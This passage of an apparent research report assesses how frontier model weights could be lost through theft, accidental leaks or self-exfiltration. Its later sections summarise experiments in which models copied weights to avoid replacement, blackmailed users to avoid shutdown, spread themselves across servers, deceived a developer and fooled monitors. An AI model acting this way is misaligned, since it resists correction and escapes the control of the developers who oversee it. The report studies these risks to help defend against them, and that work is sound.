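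Methods are easier to steal than weights. The experts considered several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They were most worried about people, including staff who accidentally give secrets away in conversation. A good idea may fit into a few sentences, so limiting how much data can leave the network would not prevent its theft. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI was a theft of this kind, and part of what Ding took was similar.

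Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model with it, but can reuse the method in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They conclude that some methods may be worth more than any single model.

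A theft of weights can also give away methods, because the weights reveal some of the techniques used to build the model. But a thief who steals only a description of how the developer trained the model cannot reconstruct the weights without paying to repeat the training.

### Who could profit from stolen weights

A state with its own data centres has the most to gain from stealing a model. It could use the model for hacking, intelligence work or AI research without the developer's filters or monitoring. Since it doesn't need to sell anything, it can also keep the theft secret.

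A rival company with the stolen weights could study them and train its own models on the stolen model's answers, and the developer would have no account to block. Selling the model openly would be riskier because the developer might recognise it. The sanctions over the Ding case show that a company can face penalties even when prosecutors have failed to prove a link to a government.

Criminals could use the model for fraud and break-ins, sell copies, or demand money from the developer for not publishing it. An insider may only want to be paid by another group that wants the model, and needs no computing power.

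Computing power limits what most thieves can do with a stolen model, because running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. Countries that are short of chips might therefore gain more from stealing methods that reduce the need for chips than from stealing a model.

Stolen weights also lose value quickly. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, a criminal can wait and get something similar for free. Theft is most worthwhile for someone who can use the lead immediately, for example to find flaws in software before its makers fix them.

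### Forecasts of a theft

Few publications give a probability that a leading model's weights will be stolen. RAND scored individual attacks but did not estimate the chance of a theft by any date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to quantify the effects of a theft, and cited Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* as an example of a study that does. Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a forecasting project published in April 2025.

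In AI 2027's main scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American developer's best model in February 2027. China has less computing power in this scenario and is falling behind, so it has a strong motive to steal. The developer has worked on defences against criminals and insiders, but is not ready for an attack by a determined state.

Both reasons are plausible, and the second fits RAND's view that stopping states takes far more security than stopping criminals. But a scenario gives a date without a probability. Its writers can believe it is the best single guess and still expect events to turn out differently.

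Estimating the probability of theft requires knowing how many serious attempts AI developers face each year and how often such attempts would get past their defences. Intelligence agencies know something about the number of attempts, and developers' security teams know something about the success rate, but neither group has published an estimate.

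## Judging the risk of accidental release

Theft takes skill, money or inside access, but an accidental release takes only a mistake by an employee who can publish files. RAND's classes of attacker therefore don't help to estimate how likely an accidental release is. The best evidence is a small number of past cases, some involving weights and some other files.

### How mistakes let files out

Wrong storage permissions are the simplest route to accidental release. Cloud storage and web publishing systems have a setting for who can open each file. If files are public unless someone marks them private, forgetting that step exposes a file, and no alarm goes off because the system is working as designed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, lists other companies that have exposed files by accident, including Google, which left internal documentation at public web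 addresses. She also notes that AI coding tools can scan public stores for revealing file names. Strangers will probably find an exposed folder sooner than they would have a few years ago.

A company can also accidentally release files inside something it meant to publish. Developers often have a program upload everything in a folder, so choosing the wrong folder or omitting a line from the list of files to leave out can add material nobody intended to include. According to Winkler's *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, an Nvidia employee uploaded the folder above the intended one to Hugging Face in December 2025. A user noticed, and people on Reddit learned of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano model shortly before its launch. Winkler doesn't specify whether the folder contained weights. Nvidia was about to publish the model anyway, so the mistake did it little harm. Heron's developer would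 have lost an unpublished model through the same mistake.

Sometimes staff publish the right files before the company has finished its checks. The upload itself looks normal, so only a release gate, which blocks the upload until someone approves it, would reliably prevent this.

The last route is limited sharing, in which a developer gives the weights to approved researchers or customers and one of them passes the files on. The developer then depends on the recipients' honesty and security, and the risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of 200 recipients independently has a 1 percent chance of letting the files out, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent.

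### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry case by case. In March someone posted a torrent link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central copy to remove. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents were soon available. Someone also posted a request on Meta's GitHub page asking to add a torrent link there.

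The size of the files was little obstacle to copying them. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under 20 minutes.

Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one GitHub copy went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. None of this affected the torrents. *Runaway LLaMA* argued that bad actors would use the leaked model while careful researchers kept to Meta's terms. Its example was a Stanford team that had made a LLaMA variant called Alpaca and was holding back the weights while it talked to Meta.

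Neither Vice nor CyberScoop identified the person who posted the link. Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which suggests that someone broke its terms on purpose. If so, the LLaMA leak was a theft by a recipient or by someone posing as one. It would be an accidental release only if a recipient had left a copy exposed. Meta's own role was not accidental, since it chose to send the files to many outsiders.

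### Miqu, 2024

Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released an old Mistral model.

The files were quantised, meaning each weight was stored with less precision so the model could run on cheaper hardware. Within days another user had converted them back to a standard format. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model and find the source of a leak, but doesn't stop copies from spreading. Mensch didn't explain whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

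Mistral's response doesn't show whether withdrawal works, because Mensch apparently didn't ask for the files to be taken down. He commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its story. He could be relaxed about an old model because the company was working on better ones.

According to Mensch, the customer's employee released the model on purpose. Unless the customer had permission to publish it, this was theft, even though the employee seems to have acted out of enthusiasm.

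### WizardLM-2, 2024

Microsoft's was the clearest accidental release of the three. In April 2024, a team of its researchers in China published the language model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it a few hours later. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether the model can do harmful things such as produce violent or disturbing content. The team wrote that it had "accidentally missed" the testing step, according to a report quoted by Slashdot.

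Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours it was available and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet anymore. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had put the model on its service almost as soon as it came out. It kept offering the model after the withdrawal and ran its own toxicity tests on it.

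Microsoft had put WizardLM-2 on a public page, so no recipient broke any terms to get it. The researchers meant to publish the model but did not have the approval the company required.

Microsoft withdrew another model the following year, this time after a deliberate release. It published VibeVoice, which generates speech, on August 25, 2025. Microsoft (2025) later explained that it had removed the code because people had used VibeVoice in ways inconsistent with its intended purpose. According to a notice on PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software, Microsoft deleted the larger version of the model on September 4. The person who posted the notice had already backed up both the code and the models, so this withdrawal after ten days was no more effective than the earlier one after a few hours.

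### A claimed release in November 2026

No confirmed accident in 2025 or 2026 has made the weights of a leading private model public, but at least one person has claimed that such weights are out. In November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, offered in *numbat* what they described as a partly trained version of Anthropic's next large model.

The user gave several reasons to believe the files were genuine, but a forger could have supplied all of them. The name "numbat" came from a comment in Anthropic's code, which had been public since March. The files were consistent with one another, but a forger could have made sure of that. The model's design matched what outsiders would expect of Anthropic, but a careful imitation would match those expectations too.

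Running the model would be a better test, but an expensive one. The full set of files was supposed to take up 7.72 terabytes, and the uploader estimated that holding the weights alone would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Hugging Face showed 5,846 downloads in a month, but this doesn't establish that anyone had a complete or working copy. The uploader listed only the first of 772 weight files and said the rest were coming. They also refused to explain how they got the files, so even if the model were genuine, we could not tell whether it had been stolen or released by accident.

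### Anthropic's exposures in March 2026

Anthropic had two accidents in March 2026, less than a week apart. Neither released any model weights, but both involved mistakes that can also expose them.

The first was in the content management system (CMS) that Anthropic used to publish its website. Every uploaded file was public unless someone marked it private, and anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve files without logging in. A security researcher who examined the file store for Nolan found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published. They included details of a private retreat for chief executives and a draft announcement of an unreleased model that Anthropic called its most capable yet. Anthropic closed the store on March 26, after Nolan's magazine alerted it. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the files did not involve its AI systems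 or core infrastructure.

The second accident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Companies usually scramble a program's source code before publishing the program. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, a file that lets anyone reverse this. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this exposed nearly 2,000 source files and more than 512,000 lines of code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reported that Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on March 31, and that within hours other people had stored the complete code in several places on GitHub. *Inside Claude Code* reported that Anthropic removed the package promptly, but that users had already made more than 40,000 copies.

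Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is fair, since nobody broke in. But if the package had contained weights, the same people could have used them whether or not there had been a break-in.

NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* counted this as the tool's second such exposure in a year. Including the website files, there were three known exposures in about a year at a company that puts a lot of effort into security. To calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how many times Anthropic published without a mistake. It updates Claude Code very often, so the rate per update may be very low, but a company that publishes constantly can expect an occasional accident even if its staff are careful. In both March cases, outsiders publicised the mistake before Anthropic did.

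The chance of losing weights in this way is probably much lower. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so its staff have no routine reason to upload them to a public site. The source map was about 60 megabytes, small enough to go unnoticed in a software package, but the weights of a leading model are tens of thousands of times larger. Companies that publish some models and keep others private, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, are more exposed because their staff regularly upload weights and may store public and private ones in similar places.

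Any developer that gives customers copies of a model takes a risk. Los Alamos is a far more careful recipient than an anonymous applicant for LLaMA, but OpenAI still depends on the lab to protect the weights of o3.

### When similar models are already free

How much it matters to lose control of a model depends on what someone could do with it that they could not already do with the best free one. Some people argue that the loss matters little if anyone can download a similar model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes a version of this argument about restricting access to Claude Mythos.

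An accidental release gives people very little new capability if the lost model is behind the best open-weight models. For example, the largest version of WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned copy of Mixtral-8x22B, which Mistral had already published, so Microsoft's accident gave people only the improvement from fine-tuning. The same would be true today of many older private models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On long simulated attacks against computer networks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so hackers would gain little if Anthropic lost the weights of Opus 4.5 now.

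The argument fails when the lost model is ahead of open models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best private models on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on hacking, but overall matched only GPT-5.2, then six months old. Attackers with a model a few months ahead can do lasting damage, even if open models catch up later.

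These estimates also understate the lead of the models that developers guard most closely. AISI counted from the private model's release date, but companies have their models for some time before releasing them. They also hold some models back from general sale, such as Claude Mythos Preview and the OpenAI research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. An accidental release of such a model could put attackers further ahead than the published gap suggests.

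The comparison has to use the ability that could cause the harm, because the gap varies between tests. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone who saw only the CyberGym result might conclude that a leak of either American model would not help hackers.

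The earlier cases fit this pattern. The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests, so people gained something from it despite its age. Its advantage was short-lived. LLaMA's was too, because Meta openly published a successor, Llama 2, in July 2023.

A model that lacks safety training can also be more dangerous than an equally capable free model, because it may never have learned to refuse harmful requests. This makes little difference to determined criminals, who can already get capable models without refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. He also cites tests in which GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its safety restrictions.

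Missing safety training matters more for ordinary users, who may download a model without knowing that nobody has checked how it behaves. More seriously, a company that never planned to publish such a model may also have left dangerous material in the training data, for example about biological weapons, and relied on filters to block questions about it. The model could then contain dangerous information that open models lack, even if it scored lower than them on general tests.

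An accident also takes away time that defenders could use to prepare. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The partners used it in controlled environments, which is safer than sending out the files as Meta and Mistral did. If Z.ai had released the weights by mistake on the first day of that period, attackers would have had the model two weeks earlier.

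## Judging the risk of self-exfiltration

No developer has publicly reported losing a model because the model copied itself out. The evidence about this threat comes from experiments and from incidents in which models did other things without permission.

A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developer intended. *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (Leike, 2023) argues that the key thing to test for this danger is whether a model can self-exfiltrate. A developer in control of a model can restrict it, move it, shut it down or delete it, and so can at least stop it from causing more harm. Once a model is able to leave, the developer keeps that power only if the model doesn't try to. Leike therefore puts the burden on the developer to prove that the model is aligned well enough not to make a serious attempt.

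### The chain of conditions

To leave its developer's control and stay out, a model must:

1. try to leave
2. reach its own weights
3. move them out of the developer's network
4. obtain computers that can run them
5. avoid shutdown afterwards

The chance of the whole chain is the chance that the model tries, multiplied by the chance of each later step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each of these chances were 50 percent, the whole chain would succeed about 3 percent of the time. But multiplying scores from separate tests would give too low an answer, because skill at hacking helps with steps 2, 3 and 4, so a model that has managed one of them is more likely to manage the next.

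The risk also depends on the number of attempts. A model that tries to leave in one run out of a million would make about ten attempts in ten million runs. But all of them would face the same security, so a defence that stops the first attempt will probably stop most of the others.

Evidence that a model can or will take one step towards self-exfiltration is weak evidence about the other steps. A model that sends off a file labelled "weights" in a test has tried to leave, but it may have no way to access its real weights. If a model copies itself because a researcher told it to, it has the skill but may never use it without being asked.

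Leike makes a similar point about steps 4 and 5. The skills a model needs to survive outside only matter once it is out, and he expects them to be easier than the skills needed to get out, because far more people have them. A high score on survival skills is therefore not alarming in itself if the developer guards the weights well. He also thinks a model could get out without being good at AI research, since it would only need to install and debug existing software for running models.

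Steps 2 and 3 depend on the developer's security as much as on the model. Leike wants developers to test whether a model could persuade their real engineers and find flaws in their real servers. Published tests mostly use simulated companies and practice targets. He adds that if security is tighter, any model that still gets out will be more capable, and so more dangerous.

### Tests of willingness

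The best-known tests of whether models try to leave date from 2024. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, gave several leading models a goal and let them find documents that threatened that goal. OpenAI published the results for its o1 model in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In one scenario, o1 found memos from its supposed developers saying that it was misaligned and that a new model would replace it. In 2 percent of cases it tried to copy out its weights and overwrite the new model, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Nobody had told it to copy itself. The system card puts "weights" in quotation marks because the files were stand-ins, which o1 could reach easily.

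Anthropic got a much higher figure that year. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on invented documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, then gave it an easy opportunity to send its weights elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent in a comparison condition. Nobody told Claude to send its weights in these trials either, and it never had access to the real ones.

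The gap between 2 and 80 percent comes partly from differences between the models and partly from differences in the set-up. None of these figures estimates how often a model would try to leave during ordinary work. Claude's apparent motive was to avoid becoming harmful, which is more sympathetic than most reasons for leaving, but Anthropic would still have lost control of the model.

In a 2025 study with a setting closer to ordinary work, Boxuan Zhang and colleagues gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a system for running software across many machines, and put the models under operational pressure. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate. Engineers often respond to heavy load by starting more copies of a program, so this behaviour may be closer to overdoing a job than to escaping.

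AISI, by contrast, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations by December 2025. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model had broken out of a sandbox, but the incident involved no transfer of weights. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had earlier found that models would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown in staged scenarios. Their 2026 update added four simulated case studies, in which models secretly changed code, helped with fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached whistleblowers. A model that blackmails someone to stay switched on might also copy itself out for the same reason, but these tests did not measure whether it would.

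### Tests of copying

Testers usually tell the model what to do, so tests of self-copying measure its skill rather than its inclination. AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, divides the job into four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out, setting them up on new computers, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, scored above 50 percent on 15 of its 20 families of tasks. A task counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts would still score above 50 percent. RepliBench also scores each skill separately, so a high total doesn't mean that the model could do the whole job in one go. The tasks for getting weights out had only simple security.

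AISI reported that models' success rate in its self-replication evaluations rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Also in 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, could copy itself to another machine. It succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to that machine.

The most complete test so far came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Air and colleagues gave each model a single prompt telling it to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered questions. The Qwen models copied their own real weights. Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's.

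| Model | Weights copied | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
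| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

The headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring skill, but the last column is closer to what someone would get by just asking. Refusals were a weak barrier, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

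Models failed at different stages. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but moved the weights across in only nine, and all nine copies worked. Claude Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of the copies could answer questions. Someone who tested only hacking would have badly overestimated how often either model produces a working copy, and testing only the transfer would have led to the same mistake about Claude Opus 4.5.

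The weights in these experiments were hardly guarded. They were on the machine where the agent was already working, or on one it could freely use, so the experiments skipped step 2. The target had one easily exploited flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and it stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also supplied the target's address and made sure it had suitable chips.

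In some runs, an agent noticed that Qwen's weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them. Private models' weights can't be downloaded this way, so the results don't carry over directly to them. Claude Opus 4.6 would have to break into Anthropic's weight store to copy itself, and its 81 percent success rate with Qwen's files is no evidence of whether it could. None of the runs was self-exfiltration, since the researchers had authorised the copying.

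Outside experts gave similar reasons for calm. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered self-replication less urgent for now than ordinary threats such as ransomware and stolen passwords. The objection about access to private weights still stands, but the one about soft targets is now somewhat weaker because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers in July.

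### Finding computers and avoiding shutdown

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same on one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, though the last copy was still able to continue.

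This is good evidence that a small model can spread across suitable machines, but not that it can find them. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones a model can also break into is probably the main bottleneck. Renting is cheap for a small model, since a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one or two dollars an hour. The best private models need far more hardware, so a copy would have fewer places to run and would be easier to notice.

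Air and colleagues suggest that a capable model could lower this barrier by distilling itself into a smaller one. Distillation is not self-exfiltration, and guarding the weights would not prevent it.

Nobody tried to shut down the copies in the experiment, so it didn't test step 5. Speed is the reason to worry, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to notice an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of the researchers, told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. He may be right, but his team didn't test that. The owner of a hijacked machine could notice 119 gigabytes being moved or chips running at full load, and could switch the machine off. Defenders would be in real trouble if copies spread faster than owners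 found them, but no published experiment has compared the two rates.

### METR's two reports

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment on the developer's computers is unauthorised internal operation.

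According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use at the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

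METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that copied itself out would usually be seeking such power, although it could also be trying to finish a task.

The evidence on monitoring was mixed too. The best models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitors could check that reasoning. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned this in private notes. If the monitors had covered those notes, as they would cover a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR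 concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time.

METR was fairly confident in these conclusions and wrote that it could state them without the caveats its earlier work had needed. But the conclusions cover February and March 2026, and the companies have since trained stronger models.

METR's second report, from October, is narrower and more tentative. It reviews one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That section covers catastrophic harm from misalignment in general, including self-exfiltration. Anthropic rated this risk low. In February it had rated the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In 2025 it had described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer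 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

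The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

Anthropic relies heavily on its models not being badly misaligned. It considers severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". If a model did have it, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. METR's reassurance rests on models' limited capabilities, so it could stop being valid sooner than Anthropic's, because capabilities are growing quickly.

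### Leaving or staying inside

A misaligned model might do more harm by staying where it is. The developer's data centres already run it, so it could skip steps 2, 3 and 4 of the chain and would only have to avoid being noticed. It would have access to far more chips than it could rent or steal, and it might be helping to build the next model. An escaped copy would probably fall behind newer models, as Leike expects.

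An earlier risk report by Anthropic treats self-exfiltration and lasting rogue deployment inside the company as separate pathways to harm. Four of its other pathways also involve a model that stays inside, so weight security would not prevent any of them. The model could deliberately do poor work across many pieces of safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, plant hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use, or poison the training data of future models.

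There are good replies to this argument. A model that stays inside has to keep hiding from the company that owns the machines, and METR found that agents could not do this at scale against an active investigation. An escaped copy no longer has to hide from the owner of its machines once it has found a safe host. Leaving also makes more sense for a model that expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon, which was the situation in both 2024 experiments.

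One threat can also lead to the other. Agents that have gained unauthorised control of internal systems may be closer to the weights, as OpenAI's agents may have been in July when they took over a research cluster. If someone then started to shut down the internal operation, the agents could respond by exfiltrating the weights.

Unauthorised internal operation currently looks more likely than self-exfiltration, because it takes fewer steps and agents have already done it. Self-exfiltration would be harder to undo. A developer that looked only for large data transfers would miss unauthorised internal operation, and one that monitored only its own agents could lose track of a copy as soon as it left.

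### Do the tests create the behaviour?

Sceptics object that experiments on models' willingness to self-exfiltrate produce the behaviour they report. The researchers supply a goal, a threat to that goal and an easy way to escape. The model has learned from a great deal of fiction and speculation about AI trying to escape, so it may simply continue the story. METR seems to share some of this doubt, since it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment in its May report.

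Some people argue that it makes no difference whether a model is playing a role, because a copy that left during the role-play would be just as hard to get back. This is true only if something in the model's ordinary work would prompt the same role-play, which a staged test can't establish.

Tests may also make models look safer than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they compared, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI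 systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because nobody had written an escape scenario for the models to follow. In one AISI test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Two of the three escape routes Leike describes involve persuading or deceiving an employee, so this behaviour is relevant to self-exfiltration even though the model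 had a different goal.

Such incidents seem to be rare across all of a developer's runs. After finding the last of its four break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further case as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). This is reassuring, but most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, which would make the rate among runs that did much higher. The scan could also have missed a model that looked for its weights on an internal network, because it selected only transcripts with signs of internet access.

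People have disagreed about whether these incidents involved misalignment. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of "misaligned goals", but later retreated from that position. By August 31, Anthropic was blaming a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who play down OpenAI's case are missing the point. It regards the models as misaligned even though they were in a sense doing what OpenAI had asked.

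The second explanation is more convincing. A configuration mistake explains how a model could reach a real company's systems, but not why it carried on despite signs that they were real. The incidents are therefore evidence against the broad sceptical claim that models only overstep when a script prompts them to, but not against the narrower claim about self-exfiltration, because no published account describes a model trying to copy its own weights.

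If a model does try to exfiltrate itself, the incidents suggest that it may do so to finish a task rather than to be free. Air and colleagues note that developers are training models to pursue goals over longer periods, and that an agent with a long task does better if it keeps running. Suppose Heron's developer asks it to keep a service online for a month, and Heron learns that maintenance will switch off its machine on the tenth day. It might copy itself to a rented server to keep the service running. Researchers who test only how models react to news of their own replacement would miss this behaviour.

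## Choosing security measures for each threat

A security measure works against a threat if it blocks a step required for the weights to get out. A thief has to gain access to the files and take them. An accidental release requires only an employee who can publish files and a system that lets the wrong ones through. A model trying to exfiltrate itself can use only the computers, passwords and people within its reach. The same measure can therefore be strong against one of these threats and useless against another.

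In the table, "strong" means that a working measure blocks the usual form of the threat, and "partial" means that it makes a loss rarer, slower or smaller. The ratings are based on how each measure works, because developers publish very little about how often their measures succeed.

| Measure | Against a thief | Against a mistake | Against the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies, fewer people with access | Partial: fewer targets, but the main store remains | Strong: staff who cannot read the weights cannot publish them | Partial: an agent has to gain access first |
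| Approval by two people | Strong: one corrupt employee or stolen account is not enough | Partial: the second person may notice the wrong file | Partial: the model needs consent, but might get it by deception |
| Encryption in storage and in use | Partial: copied files are useless without the key, but someone must hold it | Partial: helps only if the exposed files are still encrypted | Partial: agents' tools need no key, but the machines running the model do |
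| Staff vetting | Partial: finds some risks at hiring, but people change | None: honest people make mistakes too | None: it checks people, not models |
| Isolated networks | Strong: remote attackers have no connection, though insiders remain | Partial: a wrong setting exposes less, but releases still have to leave | Strong: no route to outside computers, if the isolation is complete |
| Egress limits | Partial: slow a remote thief, but not one carrying a disk | None: publishing channels have to allow large files | Strong: the network is usually its only way out |
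| Release gates | None: a thief does not ask for a release | Strong: the check comes before anyone can download | Partial: stop a model that publishes through the normal channel |
| Logging and anomaly detection | Partial: skilled intruders can stay hidden for a long time | Partial: can shorten the exposure | Partial: works only on activity that the monitors cover |
| Alignment training | None: it does not affect what the thief does | None: the error is a person's | Partial: makes attempts rarer, but cannot rule them out |
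| Fast shutdown | Partial: can interrupt a transfer, but not recall a copy | Partial: can close a public folder before the first download | Partial: stops the model inside, but not a copy outside |
| Tracing and takedown | Partial: may identify the thief, but rarely recovers the files | Partial: removes easy downloads, but not private copies | Partial: a host can switch off a copy once someone finds it |

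No measure is strong against all three threats. Isolated networks come closest, and they are also among the hardest to build.

### Restricting access

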